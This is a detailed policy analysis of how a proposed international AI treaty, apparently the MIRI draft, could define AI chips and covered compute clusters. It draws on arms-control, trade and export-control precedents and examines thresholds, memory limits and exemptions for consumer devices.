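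The definition of an integrated circuit in intellectual property law has aged rather well. It describes a product that performs an electronic function and whose elements and connections are formed in or on "a piece of material". It contains no speed, size or date, so it would cover an H100 as readily as the chip in a 1989 pocket calculator. The words "a piece" could be disputed, since many AI processors now join several pieces of silicon in one package. But the definition has lasted largely because intellectual property law protects chips regardless of speed, whereas a treaty on AI hardware has to distinguish fast chips from slow ones.

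### Chemical weapons: a purpose in the text, a list in the annex

The central prohibition in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't rely on a list of chemicals, so it still covers those that an outdated list would miss. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. An annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

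Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules, because industry uses it in enormous quantities to treat water and make plastics, but a bomb filled with it is still a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The Parties added them the following year, through a simpler procedure than a treaty amendment, but the Convention had always prohibited their use as weapons.

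The MIRI draft already has some of this structure. Its ban on large training runs covers "any computational process" that optimises an AI model's parameters, whatever hardware it runs on. If a company trained a prohibited model on thousands of gaming cards that the agency had never classed as AI chips, it would still break the treaty. A gap in the hardware definition would make the violation harder to find, but it would still be illegal. Drafters therefore have good reason to keep the prohibition in the main text and accept that the agency's lists will sometimes be late.

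The chemical weapons precedent applies only partly to AI chips. A tonne of nerve agent has few peaceful uses, but a cluster of AI chips may train a language model one week and forecast the weather the next. If a hardware treaty relied on the owner's purpose, inspectors would have to establish intentions, which counting chips was meant to avoid. The test in the MIRI draft is instead whether a chip was "designed primarily for AI computations". This depends on the manufacturer's purpose rather than the owner's, and the manufacturer writes the product description and can change it.

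A late list would also do more damage under an AI treaty, because inspectors would depend on declared hardware to find prohibited training at all. They would have no equivalent of a soil sample to show afterwards what happened at a site.

### The Information Technology Agreement: a list that stood still

In December 1996, 29 governments agreed at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to abolish tariffs on a fixed list of computer and telecommunications products. The Information Technology Agreement identified most of them by customs code and some, including flat-panel displays and set-top boxes, by written description. Customs officers could apply the list easily as long as each product had only one function.

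Manufacturers soon began to combine several functions in one device. The European Union charged duties of up to 14 per cent on certain flat-panel displays, 13.9 per cent on certain set-top boxes and 6 per cent on machines that could print, scan, copy and fax. It reasoned that a display able to show video from sources other than a computer, or a box able to record television, was a different product from the one on the list. The list's description of a set-top box also required a modem, and the EU didn't count Ethernet or wireless connections as modems. The United States, Japan and Taiwan complained in 2008, and more than two years later, in August 2010, a WTO panel ruled largely in their favour.

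The agreement provided for reviews of the list, but any change needed consensus among the participants. A first attempt to expand the list failed in 1998. A second began in 2012 and ended in December 2015, nineteen years after the original agreement, with the addition of 201 products. The additions included integrated circuits that combine several components in one package. Only about fifty WTO members took part in the expansion, so the original list and the longer one now coexist.

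Here a definition that nobody could easily change gave traders little certainty. European customs officials, and later three panellists in Geneva, decided how the 1996 wording applied to machines that didn't exist when it was written. Whoever applies a fixed list has discretion over what it means, so drafters who refuse to give an agency power over definitions should consider who will exercise that power instead.

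The problem would be worse under a treaty on AI hardware. Exporters wanted their products on the 1996 list because listed products were free of duty, but chipmakers would want to keep theirs off a list that brought inspections and limits on sale. They might deliberately design AI chips to fall outside the definition, whereas the multifunction printer outgrew its category by accident.

### The EU AI Act: a number in law that officials can change

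Unlike the other three, the European Union's AI Act puts a figure in the main body of the law and lets an executive body amend that figure. Article 51 presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP have "high-impact capabilities", which subjects them to extra duties. It also empowers the European Commission to change the figure as technology develops, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

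The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the EU's treaties confine to the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Act grants the power for five years at a time. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can revoke the power. A change takes effect only if neither objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Act sets no minimum or maximum for the figure.

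Crossing the threshold doesn't settle a model's status, either. The developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that the Act presumes, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering criteria listed in an annex. A simple number covers ordinary cases, and officials use judgment in exceptional ones. This gives a developer just under 10^25 FLOP less certainty than a fixed line would, but the developer can't rely on staying below the threshold to avoid designation.

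A treaty could copy the text of Article 51 much more easily than the institutions around it. The Commission works under a parliament that can overrule it and courts that can annul its acts. Guzman and Landsidle treat the EU as an extreme form of delegation that arose from unique circumstances after the Second World War, and note that European states have shown no interest in delegating similarly beyond Europe. A treaty agency without a parliament and courts to check it would need narrower limits in the treaty text.

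### An allocation for AI hardware

These precedents support letting governments decide what the definition means and covers, and letting the agency decide how to measure hardware against it. The MIRI draft does almost the reverse. It leaves the meaning of "AI chip" to a future annex, while its main text contains thresholds and names commercial products, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server, as examples of covered clusters. Scher and colleagues put the numbers there to make the draft concrete and think a real agreement might move them. The table shows one way to do so, with limits of 4 and 64 invented for illustration.

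| Part of the definition | Place | Illustrative content |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Main text | Hardware that can train or run AI models at a scale relevant to the treaty's limits |
| Principal measure | Main text | Total processing performance (TPP), added up across a cluster |
| Outer limits | Main text | The cluster threshold stays between 4 and 64 H100-equivalents unless governments amend the treaty |
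| Consumer exclusion | Main text | No duties for a person who owns ordinary consumer devices for personal use |
| Thresholds and supplementary measures | Annex | 16 H100-equivalents at first, with the option of adding a limit on memory |
| Test methods | Agency | How to establish a chip's speed, and what to do when the manufacturer's figures are wrong |
| Product list | Agency | Named chips with their scores |

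A statement of purpose helps an arbitrator when a new device meets the numerical thresholds but plainly falls outside what the treaty is meant to cover, or the reverse. It's also the part of the definition most open to self-serving interpretation. Almost any modern processor can run some AI model, so the wording has to refer to scale, and even then an ambitious agency could interpret it broadly. The statement should therefore guide how the thresholds are interpreted, but never create a duty by itself.

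Putting the measure in the main text protects states against the agency changing what is counted, but governments would have to amend the treaty if a new kind of processor made TPP a poor guide. Allowing supplementary measures in the annex would reduce this problem. It would also give the agency's supporters a way to include chips that score low on TPP, so the main text would have to state that outer limits apply to those measures too.

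Outer limits address the complaint that changing an annex can amount to legislating. The MIRI draft already has one, since it counts a chip as an AI chip only if it is made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. But limits also become outdated. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two to keep the same models under scrutiny. It would reach the illustrative floor of 4 in about fifteen months. Progress might be slower under a treaty that also restricted research on algorithms, but nobody knows by how much.

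Drafters could instead limit the pace of change, for example by letting the threshold halve at most once a year. After three years it could be no lower than 2 H100-equivalents, but keeping scrutiny constant would require about 0.6. Whichever kind of limit they chose, governments would lose some coverage in exchange for control, and they would have to renegotiate within a few years.

An exclusion for consumer devices belongs in the treaty's main text, mostly for political reasons. Legislators will find it easier to ratify a treaty if they can point to a sentence that keeps inspectors out of people's homes. No agency should be able to delete that sentence. But because the main text is hard to amend, any loophole in the exclusion would be hard to close. If the exclusion exempted the devices themselves, a company could fill a warehouse with gaming cards without those cards counting towards the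 cluster threshold. The version in the table exempts only a person's ordinary use, so the warehouse would still count.

Thresholds go in the annex because they will need the most frequent revision. One can object that they are the most political numbers in the agreement, and the EU's legislators evidently thought their own figure important enough to write into the law. This objection is strong if an annex is treated as mere technical detail, but weaker if the governments negotiate the first figures themselves and the outer limits hold.

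Test methods are generally the safest thing to delegate, but an agency could move a threshold by changing how it measures performance. The "sparse" speeds that TPP leaves out are typically twice the ordinary ones. If the agency began to count them while the H100-equivalent stayed at a TPP of 15,824, an operator with nine H100s would cross a threshold that previously took seventeen, even though the annex had not changed. The main text could therefore require that any new method either keep existing chips' scores roughly the same or go through the same procedure as a change of threshold.

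Drafters can easily overlook whether the product list determines which chips are covered or only records which chips meet the definition in the annex. If only listed chips are covered, owners know exactly which chips the treaty applies to, but a manufacturer can sell a new chip freely until the agency lists it. If the annex determines coverage, new chips are covered immediately, but a buyer may break the treaty with a chip that the agency hasn't yet assessed. The better choice is probably to base coverage on the annex and protect buyers who relied on the list in good faith until the agency publishes a correction. Manufacturers would then have to submit new chips for assessment before selling them, and neither they nor their governments will like the agency seeing unreleased products.

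## Choosing the measure and the threshold

Total processing performance (TPP) is the obvious candidate for a treaty's main measure, because US officials have used it in every version of their rules since 2023. But drafters could choose other properties of a chip instead of TPP or alongside it, and they also have to decide whether to measure single chips or whole clusters.

| Measure | What it tracks | Who can establish it | How it fails |
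|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed (TPP) | How fast a chip does the arithmetic of training | The manufacturer, or a laboratory with a sample | Buyers can use more chips that are slower |
| Performance density | Speed per square millimetre of silicon | The manufacturer, or a laboratory that opens the package | Extra silicon lowers the score |
| Memory size | How large a model the chips can hold | Anyone with the chip or its specification | A slow processor can have a large memory |
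| Memory bandwidth | How fast a chip can run a finished model | The manufacturer, or a laboratory with a sample | It is a weaker guide to training |
| Interconnect | How well chips share one training run | The manufacturer, or an inspector who checks the cabling | Manufacturers can slow the connections of a fast chip |
| Manufacturing process | How modern the factory's methods are | The factory | It also covers chips for phones and cars |
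| Sale for data-centre use | Which buyers the manufacturer has in mind | Anyone with the brochure | The manufacturer writes the brochure |
| Cluster size | Total computing power in one place or network | The owner, or an inspector on site | Owners can divide a cluster among several sites |

Speed is the best measure for a limit on training, because the time a forbidden run would take can be calculated more directly from speed than from any other property of a chip. Scher and colleagues accept that fast memory also matters, but judge it less important overall.

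A speed limit on single chips doesn't stop a buyer from collecting many slower ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that US export controls depend on preventing this but provide no means to do it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats the October 2023 US definition as proof that an imperfect threshold can work, because smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. That slightly overstates the definition's success, since Nvidia sold the H20 to China legally until April 2025. Still, few people smuggle what they can easily replace with something legal, so the smuggling suggests that the threshold covered chips buyers wanted.

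Performance density is useful against manufacturers who split a processor into small pieces, but a manufacturer can lower a chip's density by making the chip larger. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on 250 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.4, above the US limit of 5.92. If the manufacturer enlarged it to 280 square millimetres without making it faster, its density would fall to 5.7, which is in the weaker notification band. The buyer would lose no performance, though the larger chip would cost more to make. Density is also useless for measuring clusters, because ten chips with a density of 6 still have a density of 6 together.

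Interconnect speed is easy to adjust. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the A800 and H800 contained basically the same silicon as the chips they replaced, so an inspector would have to test a chip to tell which version it was. Scher and Thiergart suggest also using the measure to restrict how people use chips, rather than to define them. A facility might have 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. That outside connection could carry a language model's answers, which are short, but not the much larger volume of data that chips in a shared training run exchange.

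The manufacturing process and the intended market are too crude to identify AI chips well on their own. The MIRI draft sets an outer limit of 28 nanometres, a process that chipmakers brought to market around 2011, so the limit excludes hardly any modern processors. US rules use the intended market to exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, an exemption that matters mainly for consumer devices.

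Some proposals combine several measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have an international body set thresholds for processing speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect. How drafters join such tests may matter more than how many they choose. The 2022 US definition joined processing speed and interconnect with "and", so Nvidia escaped it by slowing only the interconnect. If BIS had written "or", Nvidia would have had to reduce the processing speed as well. But "or" also covers harmless machines that score high on just one measure.

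### The covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory. The limits are a TPP of 253,184 (16 × 15,824) and 1,280 gigabytes of memory (16 × 80).

Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, so an owner with two servers, a very common purchase, has exactly 16 chips. That puts the owner at the limit, and because the definition says "greater than", the chips need not be declared. Scher and colleagues give three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. But if a laboratory rated the H100 at 989.5 trillion operations per second instead of 989, two servers would have a TPP of 253,312 and would also be covered. The web version of the draft, on If Anyone Builds It, uses a slightly higher TPP of 15,840 for an H100, which raises the limit to 253,440, so the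 same two servers would still not be covered. Drafters could avoid the problem by setting the limit a few per cent above any popular configuration.

The draft refers to "effective" computing capacity, which an owner might take to mean the speed a cluster achieves in practice, often about half its maximum. A later sentence rules out this reading by basing capacity on the sum of the chips' TPP. An annex would be better without the word "effective".

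The web version has no memory test. MIRI introduced one in April 2026, in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), and it makes the definition much stricter than the number 16 suggests. By the manufacturers' published figures, an owner could keep the following numbers of chips in one place without declaring them:

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Limit by speed | Limit by memory |
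|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (larger version) | 4,992 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 256 | 12 | 5 |

The lower figure applies in each case. The memory test would largely have solved the problem the H20 caused US officials, since it cuts the number of H20s that can go undeclared from 106 to 13. But it also cuts the number of H200s from 16 to nine, and the limit will tighten further if manufacturers keep giving each chip more memory. The draft uses the term "accelerator memory", while MIRI's explanation of the change refers to high-bandwidth memory. An annex would have to choose between the two, because high-bandwidth memory is a stacked type found in data-centre chips but not in gaming cards.

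The rest of the definition determines which chips to add together. Chips count as one cluster if they are "physically co-located". The draft doesn't define that term, but its example of three servers mentions a building. If being in the same building is enough, a dealer with 17 boxed H100s in a storeroom would have a covered cluster, which inspectors would probably want to know about. But three companies that each kept a server in the same office tower would also jointly have one, and they might not know about each other.

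Chips in different places count together if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second. The A100's connections carry nearly 200 times as much, but MIRI chose the figure to avoid covering homes and ordinary offices, few of which have an internet connection this fast. But because the draft adds up the bandwidth between all the machines, read literally it would link a few dozen computers with ordinary one-gigabit connections, even if their owners had never worked together.

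Finally, chips networked to do a job jointly count together at any connection speed. This makes it illegal to spread a large training run over many small undeclared sites, but the offence would be hard to prove because, as MIRI acknowledges, the operator of one site could deny that it was part of anything larger. The memory test is meant to help, because an inspector can count the memory in one room without finding out what it is connected to. MIRI estimates that the test would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require several times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so it's less certain than a measurement. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also recommends setting thresholds for both memory and computing capacity.

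### How the authors arrived at sixteen

Scher and colleagues chose 16 mainly by calculating how long an undeclared cluster would need to reach their limits on training. They assume training in FP8, an 8-bit number format in which an H100 works twice as fast as it does with 16-bit numbers, and 50 per cent utilisation. The steps are:

- One H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in FP8.
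- Sixteen perform 3.17 × 10^16.
- At 50 per cent utilisation, that falls to 1.58 × 10^16.
- To reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, they need 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- To reach 10^24 FLOP, the prohibited level, they need a hundred times as long, which is 731 days or two years.

The paper calls these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The gain from FP8 exactly cancels the loss from 50 per cent utilisation, so the result is the same as for 16-bit numbers at full speed. If developers learned to train with 4-bit numbers, chips with the same TPP could perform twice as many operations, and both times would halve. The memory test would lengthen them, because it allows at most nine H200s, which would need about 13 days and three and a half years respectively.

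An owner would need only a week to pass the monitoring threshold on undeclared chips, and could do so easily. The run would still be illegal if it weren't reported to the technical body, but no inspector would be there to notice. A prohibited run would take two years, which is long enough to make it "somewhat impractical", in the authors' words. That is a modest claim for a treaty that might have to last for decades. Much of the protection would have to come from the treaty's ban on research, which is meant to ensure that a model trained so slowly would not be dangerous.

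The authors also considered whether inspectors could find the clusters, and on this point a threshold of 16 looks much too low. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and those below 100 to be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the difference to what a satellite can see. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. At 1,000, the cooling units resemble those of a hotel or hospital. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. They cite one image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level.

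MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants. A low limit still helps them when they find a cluster, because they only have to show that the chips exist, not what the owner did with them.

### The objection that sixteen is too low

A reader of the proposal objected online that the limit was far stricter than the danger justified. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reader rounded the speed of an H100 to 10^15 operations per second and assumed 50 per cent utilisation, so 16 of them would perform 8 × 10^15 operations per second and take 1,981 years to complete such a run. The reader thought that 64 H100s would be safe, because the largest runs had not yet caused a catastrophe and 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match one even if algorithms became ten times as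 efficient.

The authors replied that FP8 would be the better assumption, which cuts the reader's figure to about 1,000 years. They said most of the disagreement came from the training limit. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times larger. If only the largest runs were dangerous, 16 H100s would indeed be an absurdly low limit.

Other treaty proposals support the authors on this point. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both of which allow larger unregulated clusters but also much larger training runs. Dividing each proposal's training ban by its cluster limit gives the time that the largest unregulated cluster would need, at full speed, to complete a prohibited run:

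| Proposal | Largest unregulated cluster | In H100s (16-bit) | Training ban | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 16 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,010 | 10^27 FLOP | 32 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | about 101 | 10^27 FLOP | 317 years |

The MIRI draft has the lowest cluster limit of the three, but the limit is the most permissive relative to the draft's own training ban. Anyone who accepts a training ban at 10^24 FLOP should therefore find a cluster limit of 16 rather high.

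It is harder to decide whether to accept that ban. Its threshold is ten times lower than the one at which the EU's AI Act adds duties and a hundred times lower than California's for a "frontier model", as a commenter on MIRI's explanation noted. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, so the limit should be well below the scale of models known to be safe. The same uncertainty can support an even lower limit. Another commenter thought superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, about 28 hours on a single H100, and concluded that a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing a limit so low.

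### Better algorithms and the case for eight

The authors also want to keep the limit low because a cluster of a given size becomes more useful as algorithms improve. They expect the limit might have to fall, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote on *If Anyone Builds It*, a limit of 16 is already twice what Yudkowsky and Soares describe in their book as clearly safe.

How soon the limit would have to fall depends on the rate of progress. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, based on an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), though MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. At a rate of two, a limit of 8 after one year is as strict as 16 was at the start. At three, the same cut offsets less than eight months of progress, and at six, less than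 five. A single cut to 8 would therefore not help for long unless the treaty also slowed research.

Progress varies widely around these averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much more capable models became each year for the same amount of training computation. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's own scale, with a median of about 0.4. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A comparable invention would make 16 H100s as useful as 115 were before, perhaps with little warning.

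There is also evidence that small clusters gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Two of these, the move to transformers from an older type of neural network and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers made their training runs about four times larger each year in that period, so part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have come from the larger scale. If so, the owner of 16 H100s has not benefited by a factor of three each year, and the limit could fall more slowly. The finding rests partly on extrapolation, though, and a future invention might favour small clusters.

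*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers a different reason not to lower thresholds as algorithms improve. Organisations with far more computing power will reach any given capability first and can use it to prepare defences, so a model of that capability will be less dangerous by the time a small cluster can train it. This is plausible if large-scale training continues, but the MIRI draft would stop such training, so nobody would have a more advanced model to prepare with.

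### The American threshold of 12 million TPP

The November 2026 US rule on remote access already sets a legal cluster threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. This is 47 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 758 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, so using the American figure as a limit on undeclared hardware would make their training ban almost meaningless. But the same chips would take about 21 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a Chinese company that rented just under the limit could not use those chips to match the largest runs of 2025.

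That suits the rule's purpose, which according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) is mainly to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. The rule doesn't limit what American companies may train. BIS can also tolerate small customers, since requiring a licence for every rented server would burden data centres for little benefit. The MIRI draft applies to everyone, including the states that wrote it, and is meant to keep even the largest undeclared cluster too small to be dangerous.

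The MIRI draft counts the chips in a place or network, including those that are idle or still in their boxes, while the American rule counts the computing power available to particular customers. The same building can therefore fall under the American rule or outside it depending on who rents there. BIS treats data centres as linked if they share work and has no equivalent of the 25-gigabit test. That makes its rule harder to escape by slowing a connection but leaves officials more to interpret. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The draft's cluster definition has no exception based on use.

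American officials have not treated any particular amount of computing power as dangerous in itself. According to Mondaq, BIS said in January 2025 that up to 26.9 million TPP a year for a single recipient was a low amount that posed no significant risk to national security. That is more than twice the 2026 threshold, but the figure applied to buyers outside the embargoed countries.

A fixed threshold would also have opposite effects over time under the two policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold each year. If that continues, 12 million TPP will provide a shrinking share of the computation a leading developer uses, and the American rule will become stricter for companies trying to catch up. Under a treaty like MIRI's, the largest runs would stop growing, but any improvement in algorithms would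 let an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s train a more capable model, so an unchanged limit would become more permissive.

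## Keeping consumer devices out of the definition

The MIRI draft's definition of an AI chip covers far more than data-centre hardware. Article II lists GPUs and neural processing units (NPUs), the latter being small circuits that run AI features such as speech recognition on a phone or laptop. Almost every new phone contains a GPU, and many also contain an NPU, usually as part of one larger chip. An NPU is "designed primarily for AI computations", but the draft doesn't specify whether a phone chip containing one counts as an AI chip. The draft's clause on repurposed hardware could also cover games consoles.

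Several duties in the draft by Scher and colleagues apply to AI chips with no minimum quantity. Under Article VI, the technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory until someone installed it in a declared cluster. Read literally, that means no new gaming card could go into a home computer if gaming cards were AI chips. A broken AI chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction, so a household couldn't just throw out an old card. Even chips outside the AI category would need authorisation before a sale to a non-Party if they were made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which would cover most phones.

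The authors don't want any of this, and they rely on the cluster limit to protect consumers. But the limit protects consumers only from the duties that refer to it. Protection from the other duties depends on an annex that nobody has written.

### Three consumer products that crossed export limits

Export officials have covered consumer products before, and each time the problem ended differently.

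When Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999, American export rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about fifty countries, including China, India and Russia, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department and wait ten days in case an agency objected. The G4, a desktop machine for designers and home users, was above the limit. Apple ran an advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks, with a narrator who exaggerated the rule by claiming that the US government had classified the G4 as a weapon.

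President Clinton had already announced in July that the limit would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. But Congress had written the old limit into law and given itself 180 days to review any change, so the new one took effect only in January 2000, almost five months after the G4's launch. Congress later cut the review period to 60 days. In January 2002 President Bush announced a limit of 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the limit that had covered the G4.

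In April 2000, the month after Sony's PlayStation 2 went on sale in Japan, Japanese media reported that the trade ministry had put the console under export controls because its graphics processing was good enough to help guide a missile. Anyone shipping more than ¥50,000 worth, which meant two or more consoles, needed the ministry's permission. Sony presumably got it, since it launched the console in North America in October and in Europe in November. A small exporter with less legal help might have found permission harder to get.

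Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card is the closest precedent for a treaty, because the limit it crossed was written for AI chips. The card has a TPP of about 5,285 under the formula in the October 2023 rule, which is above the 4,800 ceiling for the exemption that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives to chips not meant for data centres. PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* noted that a gaming GPU was on the list of restricted products for the first time.

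For a while, even well-informed readers couldn't tell whether the rule covered the RTX 4090. Nvidia named the card among the affected products in a filing with the American securities regulator, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports*. When Nvidia reported in a later filing that the government had brought the restrictions into force early, it left the card off its list, and TechSpot took the omission as a sign that the card might not be covered. The rule did cover it, and sellers needed a licence to export it to China from 17 November 2023, according to the hardware journalist Jarred Walton.

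BIS had expected to cover some gaming cards and had created an exemption procedure for them, called Notified Advanced Computing. A seller with a written purchase order could notify BIS before the first shipment to China and wait 25 calendar days. If no agency objected, the seller received a confirmation number and could make all shipments under that order without notifying BIS again. Military buyers were not eligible. BIS soon revised the procedure, splitting it into two exceptions in April 2024, according to the bulletin *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*.

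Nvidia doesn't appear to have relied on the procedure for the RTX 4090. It released a slower card for China, the RTX 4090D, on 28 December 2023, ten weeks after BIS announced the rule. The card's TPP of about 4,708 is just below the limit, so Nvidia could sell it there freely, as PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* explained.

BIS had intended its exclusion to stop the definition from covering more gaming hardware over time, but a fixed TPP limit of 4,800 can't do that. The RTX 4090D was 11 per cent slower in AI arithmetic than the original RTX 4090. Nvidia's next top gaming card, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,704, so its Chinese version had to be 29 per cent slower to stay below the same limit.

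### How many devices make a covered cluster

The table shows how many identical devices it would take to exceed either of the MIRI draft's limits for a cluster, which are a TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The TPP values are calculated from the manufacturers' published speeds, excluding "sparse" figures. The Mac's value is an estimate because Apple publishes no such speed for its GPU. The laptop's TPP counts only the NPU, at the minimum speed Microsoft requires for its "Copilot+" label. The memory column assumes that all memory available to a GPU or NPU counts toward the limit.

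| Device | TPP | Memory (GB) | Number that exceeds the speed limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 6,704 | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 5,285 | 24 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5060 gaming card | 1,228 | 8 | 207 | 161 |
| PlayStation 5 | 329 | 16 | 770 | 81 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 2,400 | 16 | 106 | 81 |
| Copilot+ laptop | 320 | 16 | 792 | 81 |
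| Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer | 2,000 | 128 | 127 | 11 |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra, largest memory) | about 900 | 512 | about 280 | 3 |

A household with one or two gaming computers is far below either limit. Scher and colleagues also point out that nobody would cross the line by keeping a few old consoles, which is true even under the memory test. But they base their claim that few individuals own so much hardware on the price of 16 H100s, about $500,000. Consumer devices can cross the line for much less. At launch prices, 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000. Three of the Mac Studios cost less than $30,000, which a small film studio might well spend.

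Those three Macs are together about a sixth as fast as one H100. At 50 per cent utilisation, they would need more than seven years to reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Each can hold a large trained model in memory, so they are useful for running such models, but MIRI added the memory test to stop illicit training. Nvidia's larger desktop machine, the DGX Station, has roughly 750 gigabytes of memory, about a third of it on the GPU. Two DGX Stations would exceed the limit if all their memory counted.

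An annex could avoid these results and still cover the H20 by counting only high-bandwidth memory, which no device in the table has. But this would leave a loophole, because manufacturers can build professional AI hardware with ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of it and a TPP of about 8,000, and it comes in a server version. If ordinary memory didn't count, an owner could keep 31 of these cards undeclared instead of 13.

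The memory test could instead apply only to sets with a minimum speed, such as 2 H100-equivalents. That would keep the three Macs out and still cover fourteen H20s. It would do little to exclude offices, though, because 99 laptops would exceed both thresholds.

### Cafés, shops and offices

The draft's undefined phrase "physically co-located" would also cause trouble for businesses that keep many ordinary devices in one place. A gaming café with 60 computers would be below both limits if the computers had RTX 5060s, but well above the speed limit if they had RTX 5090s. So the café's owner could create a covered cluster by upgrading the graphics cards, even if customers used the computers exactly as before.

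A shop would have the same problem with 38 boxed RTX 5090s in its stockroom. Under Article V, the shop would have to become a declared facility open to physical inspection. Its government would have to register the cards, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Each sale would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. The draft also asks Parties to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computer hardware, which would be difficult for a computer shop.

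An office building with 81 laptops of the kind in the table would exceed the memory limit, without anyone having bought specialised hardware. If only high-bandwidth memory counted, a building with 792 of these laptops would still exceed the speed limit, and many office towers and university campuses contain more than that. The laptops count only if their processors are AI chips, so the cluster limit doesn't fully remove the need to define an AI chip.

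"Co-located" therefore needs a narrower definition. An annex could count chips together only if one person or organisation controls them, or if several owners use them for a joint task. That would exclude the office tower if its tenants are unrelated, but it would still cover a large company's headquarters and the café. An annex could exempt the café because its customers use the computers separately, but the owner could run AI jobs on them at night, much as some café owners mined cryptocurrency on theirs.

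Exempting shops' unopened stock would be reasonable if distributors kept records of bulk sales. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests randomly asking distributors to document that a sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. Without some check like this, a company could stockpile gaming cards and claim the exemption by posing as a shop.

### When a gaming card will match an H100

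An H100 has 2.36 times the TPP of an RTX 5090. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate by Epoch AI that computing speed at a given price improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If top gaming cards keep that pace at a constant price, one will match the H100's TPP in the spring of 2028, about 3.3 years after the RTX 5090 came out.

Nvidia's own cards improved at the same average rate, but much less steadily. From the RTX 3090 of September 2020 to the RTX 5090, TPP grew by 28 per cent a year. Most of that growth came from one step, because the RTX 4090 was 2.3 times as fast as the RTX 3090, while the RTX 5090 was only 1.27 times as fast as the RTX 4090. At the latest step's pace of about 11 per cent a year, a gaming card would not equal an H100 until 2033. The RTX 5090 also launched at $1,999, up from $1,599 for the RTX 4090, so buyers got almost no more speed per dollar.

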